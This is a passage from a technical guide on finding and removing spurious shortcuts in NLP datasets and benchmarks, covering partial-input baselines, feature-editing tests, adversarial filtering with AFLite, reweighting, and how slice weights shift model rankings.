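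The next step is therefore to train a small model on the feature values without the text. The toolkit from Simig and colleagues includes two suitable types. *Logistic regression* gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values, so its results are easy to read, but without extra terms it would score 50% on the exclamation-mark example. A *random forest* averages many decision trees, each of which can check one feature and then another, so it can find such combinations of features.

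The team should score the model on texts it wasn't trained on and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. With 1,000 test texts and two equally common labels, guessing has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a score of 55% would be about three standard errors above chance and worth investigating. Running the same model on an equal-sized random sample of the pool shows how much of its success comes from selection. If it scores 54% on the pool sample and 70% on the selected data, the selection rule has made the label much easier to guess from surface features.

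### Hiding part of the input

A *partial-input baseline* is a model given only a part of the actual text that should not be enough to answer. Researchers don't have to list the possible clues in advance, because the model learns them from the text.

The best-known case is SNLI. Crowdworkers read a caption and wrote a second sentence, the *hypothesis*, to fit each label. It should be impossible to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a caption without seeing the caption. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis could label about 67% of the pairs correctly, about twice the rate of guessing. The clues included the words "cat", "sleeping" and "not". To contradict a caption about a dog running, a writer can easily describe a cat or a sleeping dog.

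For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to hide the question and show only the options. Ovcharov (2026) tried this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* on 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. Simple rules did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Always choosing A scored 28.9%, and choosing the option with the most words scored 30.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone.

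One item, for example, asks what a person under 14 may do without a guardian, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". The Civil Code's term is "minor", not "various", so someone who knows the code could pick the right answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words. The search rarely singled out one option and scored only 12.8%, so quotation from the law doesn't explain the models' success.

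#### Subtracting the model's habits

A model can beat chance without reading the options if it favours one position and the right answer is often there. Ovcharov corrects for this by calculating what the habit alone would earn. If the model picks position j with frequency qⱼ, and the right answer is there with frequency gⱼ, then

expected score from habit = q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + q₃g₃ + q₄g₄

The following results are for the 8,128 items left after Ovcharov had removed those that Haiku could usually answer without the question:

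| Model | Picks A | Score without question | Expected from habit | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

Llama answered A almost every time, which explains its score of 29.2%. Without the correction, that score would look like a small leak. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any answer position, yet it answered half of the items correctly without seeing the question. With the question, it answered 96% of a 400-item sample correctly.

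A second method, which avoids the calculation, is to move the right answer to each position in turn and average the four scores. If a model ignores the content of the options, its score with the answer in position j is qⱼ. The four frequencies add up to 1, so the average is exactly 25%, however strongly the model favors some positions. On 400 items, Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the answer first and 65% with the answer last, but its average was 36%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 averaged 50%.

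The models might also have remembered the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, since nobody could work out an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But without the question, they answered those items no better than the other items, which suggests that memory wasn't the main cause.

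The result depends heavily on the format of the options. The same test gave chance-level results on LEXam, another set of law exams. Its options are phrases like "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and are meaningless without it.

#### Guessing the question from the options

A model can score well without seeing the question, either by using a superficial clue or by inferring what the question is. Given only the options "Styrofoam plate", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", a model might pick the can because it is the only one related to drinks. It might also work out that the question is probably about recycling and answer that correctly. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that only the first is a troubling shortcut.

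Researchers asked three strong models to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the models chose correctly but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share of suspect items fell from 83% to 6%. The share was 31% on HellaSwag and 12% on MMLU. The automatic judge that compared the guessed questions with the originals agreed with a human annotator 82% of the time.

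The 6% may be too low, because a model that had memorised an item could also reproduce its question. Balepur and colleagues found that 47% of the TruthfulQA items they checked were online, so some of the questions the model seemed to infer may have come from memory. A team can reduce this risk by running the test on new, unpublished items.

Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models tested. A partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a clue, but a model given the whole input may not need it.

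### Editing the feature while keeping the answer

A team can test whether a trained model uses a feature by changing the feature without changing the right answer, then checking whether the prediction changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an *invariance test*. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest edit that should change the answer and checks whether the prediction changes. A model that relies on a shortcut may fail either test. If it treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it may change its answer when someone rewords a sentence to avoid "not" but keeps the meaning, and it may fail to change its answer when an edit reverses the meaning but leaves "not" in place.

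Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for features as well as the editing. They applied the system to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied text. It works in four stages:

1. **Propose features.** GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, so a program can check the pattern on every example. From 5,000 examples it produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
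2. **Test the link to the label.** The system tests each pattern on part of the data with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and repeats the test on the rest. It requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times, then keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
3. **Look at the counterexamples.** It takes examples that have the feature but not the associated label, and checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often.
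4. **Edit the feature out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples without the feature. The code confirms that the feature is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the right answer is still the same. The system counts a feature as used if the model's probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

All ten features passed the third stage on both models. The editing test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Half of them are shown here:

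| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
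| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of the link in the data was therefore a poor predictor of which features the models used. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the test had only 27 edited pairs for that feature, too few to determine whether BERT used it. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was larger than the drop for one of the confirmed features, which had 75 pairs.

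The edits are another source of error. A reviewer checked 100 of them and found that 94 left the correct answer unchanged, including 45 of the 50 inference pairs. Most of the other five pairs had moved closer to neutral, for instance when "never" became "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the answer, and the model's probability for the old label fell by 80 points on those, the average would drop by 8 points even if the model used no shortcut. The reviewer considered all five pairs borderline, so the real effect is probably smaller. The same edits also barely changed RoBERTa's predictions for three of the features that BERT used, which would be surprising if many of the answers had changed.

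An edit can also change more than its target. Removing a negation often changes a sentence's length, and the system removes features together when they occur together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one of them. A useful control is a second rewrite that changes about as many words but keeps the feature. The difference between the results of the two rewrites is a better estimate of the feature's own effect.

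On film reviews, the editing test confirmed none of the 13 sentiment-word features it could check as shortcuts, and the average change was below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because reviewers express the label with words like "excellent". However, an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will probably add another favourable word. A model that just counted favourable words would also pass the test, so the result shows only that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words.

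The whole process cost about $10 in model fees for the inference data. It can only find features that fit in a line of code, so it misses most differences of style and subject.

### Which correlations count as spurious

An editing test can show that a model uses a feature, but someone still has to decide whether the model should use it. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran their system on online comments labelled for toxicity, it found features such as mentions of religion or race, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. It also found insults like "idiot" and "stupid", which had the largest effect and which many people would call good evidence of toxicity.

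Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a positive label. They argue that a competent reader knows "amazing" can appear in a negative review, through negation or sarcasm, and judges the whole sentence. Their claim is about datasets meant to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

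Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both correlated with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" depends on reviewers' tastes and could easily disappear in other data, whereas the one with "amazing" would disappear only if people used the word differently.

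A correlation can also be absent when the word matters. Take four equally common sentences:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The soup is great | Positive |
| The soup isn't disappointing | Positive |
| The soup is disappointing | Negative |
| The soup isn't great | Negative |

Each of the words "is", "isn't", "great" and "disappointing" appears in one positive and one negative sentence, so all of them have z = 0, even though changing any one of them reverses the sentiment. The words balance only because "isn't" appears in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. People don't write like that, so in real text nearly every word will have some correlation with the label. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task and can't be done by counting.

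*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features researchers call spurious do affect the label, and argues that these are more common in language tasks than features that don't. For example, deleting "not" from "The dog is not asleep" can turn a contradiction into an entailment. A model has to use the word without relying on it alone, so training it to ignore negation would be a mistake.

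Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing a dataset can work at all. They give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative phrases, but a model can memorise the pairs. It may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but the two-word phrases would then contain no information about the label. The same is true of any dataset in which every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced.

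Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that completely balancing a dataset would be undesirable. People rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model needs such defaults when the context doesn't settle the matter. They accept that balancing can reduce some shortcuts, but they favour richer contexts, models that can decline to answer or ask for clarification, and less training on large labelled datasets.

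These views lead to different instructions for someone building a dataset:

- **Gardner and colleagues** would have the builder monitor every word with the z-test and edit examples so that the label changes about half the time. If 80% of the reviews with a certain word are positive and every edit keeps the word but reverses the label, 80% of the edited reviews will be negative, so the word is just as predictive as before. Reversing half of the labels brings the share to 50%. In their data, edits to a set of yes-or-no questions reversed a little under half of the labels for a typical word and removed most of the word biases. Edits to film reviews reversed every label and left the biases about as large.
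- **Eisenstein** would have the builder list the features that should make no difference, such as the names of the actors in a film review, and deal with the correlations that involve those.
- **Schwartz and Stanovsky** would have the builder stop trying to balance everything, and add examples in which the context overrides the usual answer.

The strict standard is reasonable for a test set meant to measure understanding, because a model shouldn't get credit for spotting the word "amazing". Eisenstein's approach is more practical for training a system to sort ordinary reviews, since it removes the links most likely to fail and keeps useful ones.

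The dispute matters less when judging a filter's effect. If a rule about capital letters or length doubles the odds ratio for "soundtrack", the increase comes from the filter rather than from language or the world, so none of these views justifies keeping it. The exception is a filter that removes errors. Dropping mislabelled reviews will strengthen the link between "fantastic" and praise, and the stronger link is more accurate. Reading some of the dropped texts will usually show whether the filter removed errors.

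### What a clean audit can miss

If a feature occurs in too few texts, the audit may miss a real bias. Suppose 55% of the texts with a feature are positive instead of 50%, and the team tests 61 features with the Bonferroni correction. The team would need about 2,000 texts with that feature to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The audit report should state the smallest bias the audit could have detected for each feature.

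Comparing the selected data with the pool finds only the correlations that selection changed. If the pool came from annotators who wrote contradictions with "not", a random sample of it would still contain the shortcut but show no change. Comparing the selected data with text that different people collected for the same task can reveal such a correlation.

If a partial-input baseline scores at chance, that result applies only to the model tested. Without the question, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the 8,128 exam items that remained after filtering. Results from editing tests also apply only to the model tested, as the differences between BERT and RoBERTa show. A team that keeps using a dataset should repeat both tests whenever it trains or evaluates a stronger model.

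## Removing the examples that a shortcut solves

When an audit shows that models can guess a dataset's answers, the most direct remedy is to delete the examples that make guessing possible. *Adversarial filtering* removes the examples that a chosen model solves easily, so nobody has to identify the shortcut first. The best-known version is AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering), which Sakaguchi and colleagues designed to build WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory and applied the method to larger datasets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

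### How AFLite works

Ideally, the algorithm would find the subset on which a given type of classifier does worst at predicting labels it hasn't seen. There are far too many subsets to try, so AFLite removes examples in batches. With the settings for SNLI, it works like this:

1. **Embed the examples.** Fine-tune a language model on a random 10% of the data, then set that 10% aside for good. Use the model to turn every remaining example into an embedding.
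2. **Train many weak classifiers.** Split the remaining examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings in one part, and use it to predict the labels in the other. Do this for 64 different splits.
3. **Score each example.** Its predictability score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made while it was held out.
4. **Remove the most predictable.** Delete up to 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as each score is at least 0.75.
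5. **Repeat from step 2** until fewer than 10,000 examples reach 0.75.

The embeddings never change, so each round only has to train small classifiers.

As an example of one round, suppose there are five sentence pairs with ten predictions each, the threshold is 0.75, and a round can remove at most two pairs.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Label | Correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl is swimming in a lake | The girl is not swimming | Contradiction | 10 of 10 | Remove |
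| Two men are playing chess in a park | Two men are playing chess | Entailment | 9 of 10 | Remove |
| A chef is slicing onions | Someone is preparing food | Entailment | 8 of 10 | Keep for now |
| A woman is carrying an umbrella | It is raining | Neutral | 5 of 10 | Keep |
| A boy is asleep on a bus | The boy is not awake | Entailment | 1 of 10 | Keep |

Three pairs reach the threshold, but the algorithm can remove only two. In the next round, it trains new classifiers on the remaining pairs. Without the swimming pair, "not" no longer predicts contradiction, so the pair about the sleeping boy might rise to 5 of 10. If the chef pair falls to 6, no pair reaches 0.75 and the algorithm stops.

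Repeating the scoring left a set that was harder for RoBERTa. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable SNLI pairs in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs. After repeated scoring, which left a set of the same size, it scored 62.6%.

### Training on the filtered data

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The points lay in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate, but 75% of them also carried extra features that gave the class away. On the version with the most widely separated classes, filtering reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about the level of guessing. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so here the filter mostly removed the examples it was meant to remove, those that the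 shortcut solved.

For a test on real text, they cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa on the result. They then tested it on HANS, a set of pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow:

| What the second sentence reuses | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
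| Words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| An unbroken run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the filtered data did better in every row than models trained on three times as much unfiltered data. But the results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the last figure. The test also leaves out pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, so a model could improve just by answering "entailment" less often. On two other collections of difficult pairs, training on the filtered data instead of the full dataset changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points. The benefit seems to come mostly from weakening the word-overlap shortcut.

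Filtering can also leave a model less accurate than training on all the data. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the strongest model scored 10.4% after training on a filtered 40% of the ImageNet photo collection, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on the full collection. A team should therefore compare a filtered training set with the full data as well as with a random sample of equal size.

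### What a lower score shows

Le Bras and colleagues also used AFLite to make harder benchmarks. A stricter filter left 92,000 SNLI training pairs, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. Training on random subsets of the same sizes gave 88.3% on SNLI and 78.8% on ImageNet, so less data explains only a small part of the drops. The models are long out of date, but people still read results like these as proof that the earlier scores came from shortcuts.

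The drop doesn't show that, because AFLite selects examples by whether a model gets them right. Suppose a model has accuracy a, and a filter removes a share q of the test, all of it answered correctly. The new accuracy is

(a − q) / (1 − q)

AFLite removed about 81% of the SNLI pairs it could choose from. With a = 0.926 and q = 0.81, the formula gives an accuracy of 61%, close to the 62.6% that Le Bras and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because they retrained RoBERTa on the filtered pairs. The formula doesn't depend on why the model was right, so a model that understood every sentence and made a few mistakes on hard pairs would show the same fall in accuracy.

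A model can solve the chess pair in the example by noticing that the sentences share words, or by understanding that men playing chess in a park are playing chess. The pair could be removed for either reason, and the score is the same in both cases. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. One of the removed SNLI pairs only requires inferring that a man smiles from a caption about a man smiling behind a food stand. One of the pairs it kept combines a caption about an older gentleman speaking at a podium with the sentence "A man giving a speech". The label is neutral, though many people would say that the second sentence follows from the first.

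Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The other 20 points of RoBERTa's fall are not necessarily due to shortcuts, because the filter chose pairs by a model's predictions, and people make different mistakes. If it had removed the pairs that people find easiest, human accuracy would have fallen further. A classifier that saw only the second sentence gives more direct evidence. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so many of the removed pairs could be guessed from that sentence alone. Finding out whether RoBERTa had guessed them would take an editing test or new data without the clue.

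### Filtering only the test set

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, asked whether a filtered test still compares models fairly. They changed AFLite so that its weak classifiers learned only from training examples and then scored the test examples. They used each of 18 language models as the filter on MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense. They then tested all 18 models, fine-tuned on unfiltered data, on every filtered test set.

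Stronger filters made harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Phang and colleagues found three problems with using such tests to compare models:

- **The ranking depended on the filter.** On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled the order of the models. With every score squeezed into the range from 35% to 45%, a few answers could move a model several places. Strong models still tended to rank higher on the commonsense tests, but the exact order changed there too.
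- **The model used as the filter suffered most.** All but the weakest models fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and no model ever rose.
- **People disagreed about what was left.** Five annotators had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test pair, and at least three had to agree. The stronger the filter, the lower the agreement on the remaining pairs, while agreement was consistently high on pairs removed in the first round.

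The third problem, that a filter concentrates pairs on which annotators disagree, is the hardest to fix. If three annotators choose "neutral" and two choose "entailment", a model that answers "entailment" gets no credit, even though two of the five annotators gave the same answer. Some low-agreement pairs may also be mislabelled, and the filter concentrates those too. If 2% of SNLI's labels were wrong and the filter kept all of those pairs while removing 81% of the data, about 11% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

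Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which might make the comparison fairer but would take more computation and still favour disputed examples. For disputed examples, they suggest collecting more labels and having models predict how people's answers divide. They also advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

#### Filtering with a model that sees only part of the input

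A filter is less likely to remove easy but sound examples if its model can't do the real task. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted AFLite in this way for questions about images and videos. Their filter uses only the text. It trains on four-fifths of the test questions and scores the rest, so it can also pick up patterns peculiar to that test. For example, in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

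Brown and colleagues had the most success when people wrote the removal rules for each type of question. These rules removed 54% of VSI-Bench. A model fine-tuned on similar questions scored 57.1 with the video and 44.7 without it on the full test, and 48.7 and 32.0 on the reduced test, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% at random left the gap at 12.4, and the automatic filter widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7.

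The random comparison makes this evidence stronger than a falling score alone. The equivalent for a text benchmark would be to filter with a model that sees only the answer options, then check that accuracy falls less with the full input than with the options alone. Filtering can still distort the test. The hand-written rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate test.

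### Which training examples teach a shortcut

For training data, the easiest examples may be the wrong ones to remove. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 training images of one class, then tested whether the network mistook images of other classes for that class when they had the same line. The line had little effect when the 100 images were the easiest in the class, but the network relied on it heavily when they were the hardest. This makes sense because the line adds little when the network already recognises the object, but using it can quickly reduce the error on a blurred or unusual image. Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small set of examples meant to contain these hard cases.

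The apparent conflict with AFLite arises because the two methods measure difficulty at different points. Mulchandani and Kim measured it before adding the line, while AFLite measures it with any shortcut already present. A blurred image is hard to classify without the line but may be easy with it, so AFLite might remove that image as too predictable. In real data, the shortcut is already part of the example, so nobody can measure the difficulty without it first, and a single score can't separate the two kinds of difficulty.

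*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects training examples using difficulty scores from two models. The first model gives extra weight to whatever it finds easy, so that it learns mainly the shortcut. The second learns what the first leaves unexplained. On photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually match the species, training on the selected 10% of examples raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 11.33% over standard training. The method assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the task, and the bird photographs are a standard test case chosen because they meet that assumption.

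Whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples also depends on what is wrong with the data. In *LARP*, Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025) study filters that a data provider applies once for many different users. They delete the examples with the highest loss to remove wrong labels, and those with the lowest loss to remove planted shortcuts. In one experiment, they put a coloured patch in the corner of about a quarter of their training images, matching the colour to the label. Deleting the quarter of images with the lowest loss removed more than four-fifths of the images with patches.

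A dataset with both wrong labels and examples that a shortcut solves needs two separate filtering steps, because removing only low-loss examples leaves a larger share of wrong labels, and removing only high-loss examples discards those that a shortcut gets wrong. A provider who filters the dataset once for everybody spares each user the work, with a small loss in accuracy. In the main experiments with wrong labels, models made on average 1.2% to 2.2% more errors with the shared filter than with filters tuned to each model, which would raise an error rate of 33% to at most 33.7%.

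Pruning training data for efficiency can make a model rely more on shortcuts. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing methods for removing redundant training data can produce highly biased classifiers. A team that has already pruned its data for other reasons should check accuracy by group before adding another filter.

### Reweighting, edits and counterexamples

Deletion throws away everything else that an example could teach. *Reweighting* keeps the examples but makes some count for more during training. In the audit example, the soundtrack filter left 600 positive and 300 negative reviews that mention the soundtrack. If a filter rejected a share r of the negative ones, the team can undo the effect by giving each remaining one a weight of

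1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the weight is 2, so the 300 negative reviews count as much as the 600 positive ones. Deleting 300 positive reviews would also restore the balance, but it would leave 600 reviews instead of 900. It would be better still for the team to put back the 300 reviews that its filter rejected. When the filter caused the correlation, loosening it should be the first remedy.

Reweighting becomes less reliable as r approaches 1. At r = 0.99, only six negative soundtrack reviews remain, each with a weight of 100, so the model may learn the quirks of those six reviews. At r = 1, there are no negative soundtrack reviews to reweight, so the team has to find or write counterexamples.

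When the shortcut feature is unknown, some methods use a first model's mistakes to choose which examples to upweight. Mulchandani and Kim found that this fails when the shortcut is weak. In their photographs of faces, some of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Even when half of the men wore glasses, the first model's errors didn't separate the faces with glasses from the rest. Upweighting a model's mistakes also upweights mislabeled examples.

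Ravuru and Srivastava instead used the features that had passed their editing test. For each feature, they divided the training data by label and by whether the feature was present, drew equal numbers of examples from every group, and retrained only the last layer of the model. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 points. On the toxic comments, accuracy for the group where the model did worst reached 70.1%, the same as with hand-labelled groups. Balancing didn't help on film reviews, where the editing test had found no shortcut. The method suits a team that can name the feature and has some counterexamples, and it needs far less training than building a new model from scratch.

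Minimal edits are preferable when counterexamples are missing and the dataset is small enough for people to check. Edits that reverse the label about half the time can balance a word across labels, but Gardner and colleagues warn that the people making them have habits too, so a large edited dataset is unlikely to be free of artifacts. Having more annotators helps cancel out individual habits, but not habits they share, for instance because they all read the same instructions.

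Collecting new counterexamples from another source keeps the editors' habits out of the data but takes more searching. The new texts should resemble the old ones in length and style, or the model may learn to recognise their source. A billion pages of pretraining text are too many to edit, so the practical choice is to change how often the rule samples each kind of page.

Deletion makes most sense when the data contain many near-identical examples of the shortcut, so that removing most of them does little harm. For a test set, it is usually safer to keep every example and report results on the difficult ones separately.

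### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one clue can leave the next-best clue in place or even strengthen it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews. A word clue gives the right label for 90% of them, and a length clue for 80%, independently of each other. The team wants the word clue to be right only half the time, so it removes 800 of the 900 reviews that the word clue solves. The result depends on which 800 it removes:

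| Clues that give the right label | Before | Remove at random | Remove "word only" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 720 | 80 | 100 |
| Word only | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Length only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Accuracy of the word clue** | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| **Accuracy of the length clue** | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Random removal leaves the length clue as useful as it was, and a model that used to rely on the word may now switch to length. In the last column, the length clue has become as useful as the word clue was at the start. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports evidence that models depend more on other shortcuts when researchers mitigate one.

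Deleting examples to remove one shortcut can create another. If 60 of 100 counting questions have the answer "2", 25 have "3" and 15 have "4", removing 45 of the first group makes "3" the best guess, and it is right 45% of the time. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new answer patterns like this one, and recommend running the diagnosis again before release.

Filters based on a model's behaviour can weaken many clues at once. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that another method had classed as "ambiguous" from how a model behaved during training. After balancing its labels, they compared it with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words were linked to a label in the ambiguous subset, and the reduction included common words with only a slight bias. But they find it unsatisfying to delete a whole example because of one feature. Nearly every SNLI pair with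 "nobody" is a contradiction, so a filter that removes predictable pairs could remove the word from the dataset almost entirely. That would prevent the model from learning a shortcut based on "nobody", but would also leave it hardly any chance to learn what the word means.

Removing shortcut examples from the data doesn't fix a model that has already trained on them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested methods that adjust a trained network to imitate one that never saw certain examples. The methods failed to remove a planted spurious correlation, even when given every training example that contained the planted pattern. A team should retrain the model on the cleaned data, or at least test it for the old shortcut before trusting it.

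## Choosing evaluation examples by text features

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder, but a harder test isn't always the one a team needs. Developers choose evaluation examples for at least three purposes, and each calls for a different selection:

- To estimate performance in use, the test should contain each kind of text in the same proportion as people's real requests.
- To find weaknesses, it should contain plenty of any text on which the model might fail, however rare that text is in use.
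- To cut cost, it should be a small set whose score comes close to the score on a full benchmark.

One selection rarely serves all three purposes. If 1% of requests contain legal text, a representative test of 500 questions will have about five with legal text, too few to reveal a weakness. Adding 195 more would reveal it, but legal text would then make up 29% of the test, and the total score would no longer reflect performance in ordinary use.

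### How slice weights decide a ranking

A *slice* is a subset of evaluation examples that share a feature value, such as all the short ones. If the slices cover the whole test without overlapping, then

total score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where aⱼ is the model's accuracy on slice j and wⱼ is that slice's share of the test. Anyone who chooses the questions also sets the weights, and the weights can decide which model wins:

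| | Short items | Long items | Total with 70% short | Total with 40% short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | **78%** | 66% |
| Model B | 80% | 65% | 75.5% | **71%** |

Model A leads by 2.5 points on one test and trails by 5 on the other, though neither model has changed. The two models tie at 74% when 60% of the items are short.

Changing the weights of slices can reverse the ranking of two models only if each model is ahead on at least one slice. This may be why rankings on some benchmarks are much more sensitive to weighting than on others. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) reports results for 100,000 random weightings of the items in several benchmarks. On ANLI, an inference test, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On a set of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, models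 swapped places in less than 0.01%.

Realistic changes to the mix of examples can also change model rankings. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, draws its cases from five sources. Leaving out one of them, PMR-Reddit, moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth, while the top and bottom models kept their places. *BenchScope* used six whole benchmarks as its slices. Weighting them randomly changed which model ranked first in 38% of trials, and weights close to equal changed it in 12%.

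A team that knows the mix of requests in use can correct an old result by putting the new weights into the formula. The corrected score has a standard error of

√( w₁²a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ )

where nⱼ is the number of items in slice j. Suppose model A took a test with 700 short and 300 long items, but only 40% of real requests are short. Its corrected score is 66%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. A new test with 400 short and 600 long items would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Reweighting can't help with a slice that has no items, and it assumes that the long items in the test resemble the long requests in use.

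### Predicting where a model fails on HellaSwag

Simig and colleagues used text features to look for weaknesses in OPT-6.7B, an open language model that Meta released in 2022. They tested it on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, and counted the ending with the lowest perplexity as its choice.

For each item, they computed features twice, once for the passage with the right ending and once for the three versions with wrong endings joined together. They then sorted the items by one feature at a time and measured accuracy in buckets of 100. Accuracy varied with several simple features, including the number of sentences and how concrete the words were.

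Next, they fitted a logistic regression on all the features to predict whether OPT would get an item right. OPT was right 90% of the time in the bucket with the highest predicted scores and less than 40% of the time in the bucket with the lowest. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

According to the paper's appendix, these figures come from a part of the data that the regression was not fitted to. The predictions also determined the two buckets, so nobody picked them afterwards for their extreme results. If each bucket contained 100 items, the 95% margins of error would be about 6 and 10 points, far too small to explain a 50-point gap.

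The range is probably wider than a typical task would show, because Simig and colleagues chose HellaSwag for having the "most interesting correlations" of the available tasks. They also report no held-out check for the single-feature results. The features depend on knowing which ending is right, so a team couldn't use this regression to predict failures on new requests.

The regression gave average letters per word a weight of −0.44 for the right ending and +0.62 for the wrong endings, so OPT tended to do better when the right ending had short words and the wrong ones had long words. We would expect this if OPT used the shortcut of favouring short words regardless of meaning. But several features overlap, such as letters per word and syllables per word, so individual weights are hard to interpret. Editing the endings to change only their word length would be a better test.

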